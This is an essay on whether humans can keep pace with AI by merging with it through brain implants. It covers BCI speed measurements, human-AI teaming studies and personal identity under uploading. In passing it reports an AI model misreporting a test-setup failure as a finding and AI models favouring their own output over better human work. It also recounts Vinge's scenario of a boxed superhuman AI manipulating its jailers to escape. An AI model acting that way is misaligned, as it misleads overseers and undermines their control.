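Musk's case for merging assumes that people think much faster than they can type or speak, so a faster connection would let them communicate more of their thoughts. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Surgeons have now implanted enough of these devices that researchers can check his assumption against measurements.

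### From neuron to computer

The best-documented user is a man with ALS, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling the muscles. When he joined a trial in 2023, he was 45 and paralysed, and his speech was very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how surgeons placed four grids of 64 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles. When he tries to say something, neurons there fire and the electrodes pick up small electrical changes. Wires through his skin carry the signals to computers on a cart. Every 80 milliseconds, a program called a decoder estimates which speech sound he is attempting, and language software turns the sounds into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic copy of his old voice can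 read them out.

The decoder learned from his attempts to say known sentences. It detects when he tries to move his mouth and does not read his private thoughts.

Electrodes detect only the neurons very close to them, and they can scar the tissue around them. A thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, according to Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026). Aleph is developing a rival method that sends ultrasound through the skull to map blood flow, which increases where neurons are active. This covers far more of the brain, but blood flow responds a second or more after the neurons do.

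Sending information into the brain is harder than getting it out. A decoder can work from a small sample of neurons because many neurons carry information about the same word, and the user can see and correct a wrong guess. A device that sends information in has to produce a pattern of activity that the brain can interpret. Its current excites whatever neurons are nearby, including some with unrelated functions, and nobody knows which pattern would represent a fact such as the date of a battle.

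Writing signals into the nervous system works best where the layout of the nerves is simple. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve at points that correspond to different pitches. Stimulation can also give users of robotic arms a sense of touch, which improves their control. Vision has proved harder. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) noted in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that after decades of work on retinal implants, every patient was still legally blind. In a trial published in 2025, a newer chip allowed most patients to read letters again. Speech implants send no stimulation back to the user, according to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*.

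Skills may be harder to write into the brain than sensations. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) considers copying a pattern of activity from a pianist's brain into another person's. The pattern would suit the pianist's hands, muscles and way of correcting mistakes, so the other person would still need to practise, though stimulation might speed up the practice. Jiang leaves open whether a device could ever write facts or concepts.

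### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister's paper is better known for its estimate of how fast people think. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each keystroke might seem to carry five or six bits, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about one. The typist therefore produces

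2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Expert typists depend on this predictability, and slow down sharply if they have to type random characters.

People seem to process information slowly even when their fingers aren't holding them back. Zheng and Meister looked at feats in which people take in information before acting on it. Tommy Cherry, who solves Rubik's cubes blindfolded, inspected one for about 5.5 seconds before a record solution. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards managed about 18 bits a second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed about 5. All the rates in their survey fall between about 5 and 50 bits a second, with reading and recognising objects near the top.

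The senses take in far more. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, so the brain acts on roughly one bit in every hundred million. A single neuron in the cortex can carry about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person expresses. Nobody knows why the overall rate is so low. It may be because brains evolved to steer a body that can only be in one place, and so make one decision at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another.

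Many people feel that they have far more in their heads than they can express. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". They argue that a person could do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and mistakes this for being able to do them all at once. They predict that Musk's brain will communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes he uses, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. They expect machines to take over activities that run too fast for people, and think people should stay out of the way.

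### Objections to the count

The figure of ten bits a second depends partly on the unit measured. *What Needs to be Known* (2025), a paper on comparing human speech with animal communication, cites estimates of about 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for its words. The difference hardly affects Musk's argument, because even 50 bits a second is negligible compared with a computer's trillion.

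A more serious objection is that the count leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, estimates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. He assumes 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions (about 3.3 bits), sampled ten times a second. This figure overstates the information in movement, because a walker's next position is easy to predict. Angle is more convincing when he says that people want to feel themselves move and see, even when they could complete a task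 by saying a few words to a robot. He also explains that a slow output can still need a good sensor, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate.

All these measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so Jiang raises the possibility that they miss a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. This possibility matters most for merging. Meister replies in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that perception runs at about the same rate as movement, so slow fingers or a slow voice can't be the main constraint. The cube and card records support him, but they measure what people could remember and use afterwards, so they can't rule out a faster stream that never reaches memory. For now there is little evidence that one exists.

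Bits per second are also a poor measure of the quality of thought. A chess player who takes ten minutes to choose among 32 moves produces less than a hundredth of a bit per second, while a beginner who picks one at random in a second produces five. A faster channel wouldn't turn the beginner into a grandmaster. *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, by mdserruya, makes the same point about bonobos, whose eyes, ears and hands take in and put out information about as fast as ours. Bonobos think differently because their brains differ, so even a perfect Neuralink wouldn't make one think like a human.

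### What the devices have achieved

In 2021 the best speech implant produced about 15 words a minute, roughly a quarter of them wrong, from a vocabulary of 50, according to the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026). The man with ALS now averages 56 words a minute at home. Over nearly two years he used his implant for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present and communicated almost two million words. He also kept a full-time job. His carers need about 20 minutes to set up the equipment each day.

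Card and colleagues also report word accuracy above 99%, but the participant reached it while copying sentences from a screen and trying to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. At home he mouths the words silently, which is faster and less tiring, and the decoder got 53% of his sentences completely right at the first attempt. He corrected another 13%, rated 26% "mostly correct" and rejected the rest. His ratings were fairly generous, since one of the mostly correct sentences reads "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

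*Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a system that speaks aloud about a second after the user starts trying to speak, at 47.5 words a minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary. Two people with paralysis typed on a virtual keyboard by attempting to move their fingers, and Machine Herald (2026) reports a top speed of 110 characters a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. An outside researcher says in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* that this is dramatically faster than most earlier spelling implants.

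The last column of the table applies the typist's sum to each result, ignoring errors.

| Task | Users | Words a minute | Accuracy | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation at home by implant | 1 | 56 | 53% of sentences right at first attempt | 4.7 |
| Copying sentences aloud by implant | Same man | 31 | Over 99% of words | 2.6 |
| Copying sentences silently by implant | Same man | 50 | 96.5% of words | 4.1 |
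| Typing by attempted finger movement | 2 | Up to 22 | 98.4% of words | 1.8 |
| Average typist, no implant | | 51 | | 4.3 |
| Fast typist, no implant | | 120 | | 10 |
| Clear speech, no implant | | 160 | | 13 |

Researchers measure cursor control differently, by asking the user to click on a chosen square in a grid. On a grid of about 1,000 squares, each correct click carries about 10 bits, so one correct click a second scores 10 bits a second. A click on an ordinary screen with a dozen useful buttons would carry less than four bits. The man with ALS scored 2.9 bits a second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports Neuralink's own figures, in which several of its users have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits a second typical of able-bodied people with a mouse, and one passed 10 in his first week.

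Paradromics advertises a much higher rate for its implant, over 200 bits a second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. But the company measured this in sheep, by decoding which sounds they were hearing. The sheep weren't trying to communicate anything, so the rate shows only how much information the device can pick up.

All the human users had lost an ability, so these results can't show whether an implant would make a healthy person more capable. The closest thing to enhancement is probably a 2018 experiment by Wake Forest University and the University of Southern California. Researchers recorded brain activity in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes for medical reasons, then stimulated each patient's memory areas in patterns copied from that activity. Scores on a memory test rose by about 35%. Epilepsy often damages memory, so healthy people might gain less. Many laboratories have passed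 weak currents through the scalps of healthy volunteers, with small and inconsistent effects on memory and attention.

### What the companies have shown and promised

Neuralink is the furthest along of the companies that talk about merging. In late November it received permission from the US Food and Drug Administration to start a pivotal trial, the stage whose results can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in its studies and that the implant remains experimental. The company has shown that paralysed people can use the implant to control computers and robotic arms. Users have typed at up to 40 words a minute, and the company is aiming for 140, close to the speed of ordinary conversation.

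Restoring sight is still a plan. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a human vision trial as "upcoming" and reports an implant in a blind cat called Kaya. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* quotes Musk predicting that the company would beat the record for cursor control "by orders of magnitude". But Neuralink's best reported result is roughly three times the 3.7 bits a second that academic researchers had reached in 2017.

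Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and others. The company plans to read the brain with ultrasound, after adding proteins to neurons to make their activity easier to detect. Some of its founders had already used ultrasound to image patients' brains at a nonprofit. But Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that most of the technology doesn't yet exist in a form anyone could put in a medical device. Getting the proteins into neurons would probably take gene therapy, and no current therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. One founder expects the work to take "many years".

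Subsense, the company Kurzweil advises, wants people to inhale nanoparticles through the nose. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. At a September event, it showed a cap that didn't work. Oreskovic (2026) describes the cap in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* as a cross between a baseball cap and a bike helmet.

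Conduit, another start-up, hopes to turn thoughts into text with sensors outside the head. It says it has recorded about 10,000 hours of brain activity from thousands of volunteers while they talked or typed to an AI. That is a lot of data for training a decoder, but the skull blurs brain signals, and more data can't restore detail that never reached the sensors. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech, which is also trying to avoid surgery, raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain with ultrasound.

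A safe device that needed no surgery would remove one big reason for healthy people to refuse an interface, but it wouldn't necessarily carry more information than an implant does.

### Is the limit in the link or in the brain?

For paralysed people, the link between brain and computer is plainly what limits the speed of communication. The man with ALS communicates at about a third of the speed of clear speech, and better electrodes and decoders could close much of that gap.

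For healthy people, the evidence suggests that the bottleneck is in the brain. Neuralink's best users bypass their hands completely, yet they score only slightly above ordinary mouse users. If hands were the main limit, we might expect a bigger improvement. This is weak evidence, because today's decoders are still noisy and might be hiding a faster signal. The evidence is stronger for information entering the brain. The optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits a second, and a fast reader uses about 45, so a second input channel wouldn't help much. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it".

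An interface could get round part of the limit by reading things its user hasn't chosen to say. Jiang lists attention, fatigue, emotion and words that a person prepares but holds back. A computer could use these signals to guess what the user wants and save them some effort. But a user who considers a word and rejects it doesn't mean to send it, so they still have to confirm the guess at human speed. Otherwise, the machine will collect more information about the user without giving them any more control over it.

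This assessment would change if people composed their own sentences through an implant at, say, 500 words a minute, or about 42 bits a second, and agreed afterwards that they had meant every sentence. The test would have to exclude words that a language model could fill in by itself, since software that expands five words into 500 doesn't carry any more of the person's thought. The assessment would also change if people learned new facts through stimulation several times faster than by reading, and remembered them a month later. An implant that let someone follow two conversations at once would be even more surprising, because it would loosen the restriction to one train of thought. People who wanted to think faster than their brains allow would probably need hardware that does some of the thinking for them, which is a much bigger undertaking than a faster connection to the brain.

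## What a human adds to a human-machine pair

Even if such hardware existed and connected well to the brain, a person joined to it would still have to compete with AI systems that work alone. The outcome would depend on how much of the work has to wait for the person and whether the person improves the result.

### The slowest part of a job

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job achieves little if the rest takes as long as before. Suppose a share *h* of a task must pass through a human, and a machine does everything else *k* times faster than a person would. The whole task then runs faster by a factor of

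1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

An AI that works 1,000 times as fast as a person could finish a 1,000-hour project in an hour. If a human must do 10% of the project, the AI's part takes 54 minutes and the human's part takes 100 hours, so the project runs only about 10 times faster than it would without AI. If the human share is 1%, it runs about 91 times faster.

| Human share of the task | AI 10 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster | AI a million times faster |
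|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the human does 10% of the work, replacing the AI with one a thousand times faster raises the pair's total speed-up from 9.9 times to 10 times. The pair can keep up with improving machines only if the human's share of the work keeps shrinking.

An implant might speed up the human's part instead. If it tripled the person's speed, the project with a 10% human share would run about 29 times faster, a large gain but still far below 1,000. Measurements of brain interfaces so far give little reason to expect even a tripling for healthy people.

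Amdahl's rule is only about speed, though. A client would rather wait four days for a correct bridge design than get a faulty one in an hour, so a slow pair could still win if the human improved the work enough.

### Human-computer chess

Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together. Vinge suggested human-computer chess teams in *The Coming Technological Singularity* in 1993. Programs could already beat almost everyone, and he wondered how a human might use that power "to get something even better".

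In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a six-game match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each player using a computer. The match ended 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, so the machines seem to have cancelled out much of his advantage. In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs who were good at handling chess software won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers.

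Correspondence chess is an even better test of what the human adds. Players have days to consider each move and may use any software, so human slowness is only a slight handicap. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), Jon Edwards, a world correspondence champion, describes how he used to beat players who had strong engines. In one opening, a published guide recommended castling, and engines did too because the resulting endgame left White a pawn ahead. Edwards saw that Black could force a draw in that endgame by blocking the dark squares. He moved a rook instead and reached a winning endgame that was too many moves ahead for the engines of the time to find.

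Engines then caught up with human-computer teams. An engine running alone won a freestyle tournament in 2017, and the best team came third. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, which promotes a 2018 collection of games, still described opening research as a collaboration between human and engine. Edwards thinks neural-network engines changed everything soon afterwards.

Edwards won the 2020–22 world correspondence chess championship with two wins and fourteen draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from an opponent's apparent clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other 120 games in the event produced one ordinary win. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one particular game and failed. The next final began in 2022, and by one chess player's count its first 126 completed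 games were all draws. The correspondence federation, ICCF, announced in August 2025 that this final had ended.

These draws don't prove that the human adds nothing. Chess may be a draw whenever neither side makes a serious mistake, and then even a helpful human couldn't produce a win. A better test would match Edwards and his computers against the same computers operated by a novice. Still, a contribution that almost never changes the result matters little in a competition. About twenty years passed between Deep Blue's victory and the 2017 tournament, and people in other professions may have less time before their contributions matter as little.

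### When people improve on the AI

Experiments outside chess show that a human working with a good AI can do worse than the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

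The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. In one experiment, people identified birds in pictures with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, while together they reached 90%. In another, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, while together they reached 69%. Pairs tended to lose accuracy on decisions and do better at creating content, though few of the experiments tested content creation.

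A human reviewer who improves one AI's answers can make a more accurate AI's answers worse. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the reviewer catches half of its ten errors but also overrules one in thirty of its correct answers. The reviewer fixes five answers and spoils three, which raises the score to 92. If a later AI gets 98 right and the reviewer's error rates stay the same, the reviewer fixes one answer and spoils about three, so the score falls to about 96. At these rates, the reviewer starts to lower the score once the AI is right about 94% of the time.

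In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Users left out important details and sometimes ignored correct suggestions. The participants were members of the public and the models are now old, so doctors with current AI could do much better.

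People can also misjudge whether a pair is working well. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR reported in 2026 that newer tools probably do speed programmers up, but it could no longer measure the effect reliably, partly because many programmers didn't want to work without AI. These experiments compare programmers' work with and without AI, so they don't measure whether a programmer using AI does better than AI alone.

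### Supplying aims instead of labour

A defender of merging can answer Amdahl's rule by saying that the human should set the aims and let the machine do the work. Suppose a project would take a person 10,000 hours, but an AI needs only one hour of human instruction to do it. An AI 1,000 times as fast as a person would take ten hours alone and the pair would take eleven, so the human would hardly slow the machine down.

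People can give a machine an aim without merging with it, because they can type the aim. This is harder when the aim has to change along the way, because people need time to understand the results before they can revise it.

Relying on the machine to explain the results saves time, but it could let the machine influence the aims a person sets for it. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, so each of their seconds gives him more than eleven days to think. Given years of his own time, he could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Vinge was arguing that people couldn't safely confine a superhuman machine, but a person who relies on the machine's advice when setting its aims is in much the same position as the jailers.

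The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows both how much a human can contribute and how quickly the AI can take over. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved it with Claude, the company's AI. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes him recalling that he had secretly planned since his student days to attack the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might help.

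*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces more of the account. Alpöge noticed two very different ideas working together in a simplified "toy" problem and guided the work to a comparable situation in the real one. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

Alpöge gives one example from the proof, which descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem. Stepanov's method relies on a function being zero several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using √*X* links for a sum over numbers up to *X*, or 1,000 links for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and he says there were tens of such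 moments.

Alpöge chose the direction and recognised which analogy might work, so he supplied far more than an aim. Nobody ran the same Claude without him, so we can't tell how much his guidance mattered. An earlier project offers only a rough comparison. In August, a paper with Claude as its author presented a new result on the same subject and credited an Anthropic employee, Jarred Sumner, with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Anthropic described the result as an unintended byproduct and noted that Claude couldn't resolve the hypothesis itself. But in October, OpenAI published the first result in Alpöge's timeline of the proof, so he and Claude could build on ideas that weren't available in August.

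People also did little of the work of checking the proof, which is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all his computer checks finished without errors within a day. He has started a guide for human readers, with help from three AI systems. Its second version has 265 pages and still leaves thirteen steps unproved.

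Some mathematicians and philosophers think people should now contribute understanding. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett also quotes Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to focus less on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof for them. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* and argue that a proof must give humans insight.

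Understanding is valuable, and nobody can understand something for someone else. But the hypothesis is true whether or not anyone follows the argument. If every discovery had to wait until people understood it, humans would do a larger share of the work, and human-machine pairs would fall further behind AIs that didn't wait.

### Why substitutes can beat assistants

Barnett and colleagues use cleaning to argue that machines that assist workers will lose to machines that replace them. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm can help a worker clean, while a robot could do the whole job. The assisted worker still has to be in the room, so the number of rooms being cleaned at once can't exceed the number of workers. A factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once without any workers. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to virtually every job.

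As long as each unit of work needs some human time, the supply of people limits the total, however good their tools are. This is Amdahl's law applied to quantity. Merging with machines doesn't remove the limit, because a merged worker is still a person with a very good tool, and a company can't manufacture a thousand more of them in a month.

The example assumes that the robot cleans as well as a person. If robots got stuck in one room in a hundred, and a person spent an hour on each of those rooms, every hour of human work would support a hundred rooms. The most competitive arrangement would then be a few people with many robots. This is a kind of complementarity, but it requires far fewer people than before, and none of them would need to merge with a robot. Whether everyone else could still earn a living depends on wages and on who owns the robots.

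### Judgement on open-ended work

People probably have the best chance of remaining useful in work that is hard to check. Epoch AI tested this by giving six models 11 realistic tasks from its own jobs, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

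They count 65% as a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, when a competent colleague would have asked whether the set-up was at fault.

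Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, so leaving the final choice to the AI could discard the human's contribution.

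Finding the faults takes time even when most of the work is good. If checking and repairing a report takes a person a quarter as long as writing it, the pair can work at most four times as fast as a person alone, however fast the AI becomes. Faults may also be getting harder to find. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that the gaps are harder to describe now that they no longer come from simple errors.

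For now, people still add a good deal. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. It is less clear that this will last. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. By November, two Claude models had also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. People may contribute open-ended judgement for longer, since developers find it easier to train AI on tasks that a computer can mark.

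Some judgements will also stay with people because they are about what those people like. A couple planning a house are the authorities on whether they like the kitchen, even if an AI could predict their answer. Such choices take little time and no special skill, so people can keep making them without an implant.

Amdahl's rule would apply within a merged person's mind. If 10% of each train of thought still ran through neurons at their natural speed, the merged mind could think at most ten times as fast as an ordinary one. A machine without neurons would not have this limit. Reducing the biological share to 0.1% would raise the limit to a thousand times, but the machine would then do 99.9% of the thinking.

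## Whether the merged person would still be you

A mind that did 99.9% of its thinking in hardware might be fast enough to compete, but this would protect the person who merged only if that person still existed. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) asks whether the resulting mind would be conscious, meaning that it would feel like something to be that mind, and whether it would be the same person. The answers can differ. If I had a perfect twin, my twin would be conscious too, but that wouldn't help me if someone shot me.

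"The same person" is also ambiguous. When we say that a war made someone a different person, we mean that her character changed. She still exists, and may regret the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates this kind of change from the question of persistence, which is whether she still exists.

### What it takes to go on existing

On physical accounts, you last as long as your living body does or, in some versions, your brain. This fits everyday life, since every death we know of is the death of an organism. But the version based on the body implies that if surgeons moved your brain into another body, you would stay behind without a brain, which few people believe.

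The first psychological accounts relied on memory, and Thomas Reid published a well-known objection to them in 1785. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as an officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If memory determines identity, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy, which is impossible. Later philosophers therefore allowed indirect links. You are psychologically continuous with someone in the past if a chain of memories, beliefs and intentions, each helping to cause the next, connects the two of you. Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century hold some version of this view.

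Kurzweil holds a computational version of this view. In *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every millisecond, but the pattern can last for years. Much of the brain's material does turn over, though he exaggerates when he says that even neurons replace all their molecules within weeks. Neurons keep most of their DNA for life.

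The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed that a person's survival consists of such continuities, and concluded that identity is not what matters. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, explains the idea by asking whether England after 1066 was the same nation as before. Once we know what changed and what didn't, we only have to decide how to use the word "same". Parfit thought this was true of people as well. In his view, we can reasonably care that someone in the future will have our memories and carry out our plans, whether or not that person counts as us.

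Other people believe in a soul, or deny that there is any self to survive. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, 17% a biological view, and 12% the view that identity is a further fact beyond psychology and biology.

### Three cases

| Account | Implant that adds memory | Neuron-by-neuron replacement | Scan that leaves the original alive |
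|---|---|---|---|
| Same brain | You survive | You die once too little brain is left | You are the original |
| Psychological continuity | You survive | You survive, if artificial parts carry the links | Both have a claim, so the account needs an extra rule |
| Same pattern | You survive, if the pattern may change a little | You survive | Both are you, which is impossible |
| Parfit | Nearly everything that matters continues | What matters continues | What matters continues twice |

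It is easy to argue that you would still be you after getting an implant. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, suggest that memory aids could even strengthen psychological continuity, for example in someone with Alzheimer's disease. Only a strict pattern view has trouble with implants. Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, asks whether a memory chip bought to do better at law school would be too sharp a break in the pattern, and finds that the view doesn't settle the question. But studying law changes the pattern too, so any believable version of the view must allow some change.

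### Chalmers on gradual replacement

Chalmers first asks whether you would stay conscious if tiny devices replaced your neurons one at a time, each responding to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did. Your behaviour couldn't change, but your consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or remain. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one neuron, or even part of one, would end it completely. If it faded, you might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked the same as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness would most likely remain, even when no neurons were left.

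This is a good argument, but it assumes perfect replacements, and it rests on which outcome seems stranger, which is not proof. Someone who thinks that consciousness is essentially biological can accept that it would fade. The patient's insistence that it hasn't faded is no evidence against this, because devices that copy all of a brain's behaviour will copy the insistence too.

Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1% of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. After the first month, he is surely still Dave. Each later replacement also seems to preserve his identity, so the wholly artificial person at the end is Dave too. Anyone who denies this must say either that one of the replacements kills him or that he survives to a smaller and smaller degree. If Dave stays awake throughout, with no break in his stream of consciousness, Chalmers considers that an extremely strong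 reason to say he survives.

Chalmers is less sure about faster methods. If Dave can survive replacement over years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours, then minutes, then all at once. But if a scanner copies Dave and leaves him unharmed, the biological Dave seems to be the real one and the digital Dave a copy. Destroying the original afterwards doesn't seem to turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers finds both arguments forceful, though they can't both be right. His instincts favour survival, but he would hesitate before a scan that destroyed his brain. He would happily choose gradual replacement over life in an increasingly slow biological body.

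Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that this preference for gradual replacement is rational. One objection is that speed can't matter, because replacing a brain at 1,000 neurons a second takes about 1,000 days, and there is no obvious faster rate at which the process would start to kill you. Weber responds that if a garage replaces your car's faulty parts over the years, you still have your car, but if it throws everything away in one day and builds the same model from new parts, you have a different car. Weber's explanation is that a lasting object largely causes its own later states, and sudden replacement breaks most of those causal links. This justifies treating gradual and sudden replacement differently, but it doesn't establish a safe speed.

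### The trouble with copies

Kurzweil saw the problem for his own view. He imagines someone telling him one morning that they have successfully copied him into a more durable form and no longer need his old body, and says he "may beg to differ". He reasons that the copy can't be him, since it could exist without his knowing, so copying him and destroying the original would end his life. But gradual replacement also leaves a new Ray and no old one, so it should end his life too, and yet nature is already replacing the material in his body all the time. He left the puzzle open in 2002. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, he says that gradually adding artificial parts will disturb identity no more than the natural replacement of cells does.

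The philosopher Susan Schneider, in an excerpt in Nautilus from her 2019 book *Artificial You*, illustrates the difficulty with a case from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. He climbs out of the scanner and realises that he is still the man with the tumour. If having the same pattern makes someone Jake, then he and the android are both Jake, but one person can't be two people.

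A defender of the pattern view could add that a person must follow an unbroken path through space and time. With that condition, Jake is the man who leaves the scanner, as he seems to be, but uploading can no longer save anyone. Schneider points out that few customers would then sign up to be uploaded.

Another repair is to say that you survive as the upload only if there is exactly one. Weir points out that you would then survive if technicians loaded your mind onto one computer, but die if they loaded it onto two, since neither upload would be you, even though nothing went wrong on the first computer. Parfit asked how "a double success" could be a failure. David Lewis, an American philosopher, avoided this problem by saying that two people had shared your body all along and the uploading merely separated them. On his view, the number of people sharing your body now depends on how many uploads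 technicians make in future.

Turner and Schneider add that a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas people exist at particular times and places. Kurzweil could reply that a person is a running program. That view seems better, but running the same program on two computers produces two separate runs, which makes it even harder to see the copy as the original person.

Philosophers remain divided. Respondents to the 2009 survey considered a machine that destroys a traveller and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter. Chalmers reports that 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death.

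### Schneider's argument against radical enhancement

Schneider still calls herself a transhumanist, meaning someone who favours using technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. She objects to particular methods of doing this. She and Turner imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which transfers all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

Her first concern is consciousness. Nobody knows whether microchips can support it. If they can't, and chips replace the parts of the brain responsible for it, the person becomes what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves normally but feels nothing. In Horgan's interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she adds that this would limit how far humans could be enhanced. Machines would not face this limit, because they could become more intelligent without being conscious.

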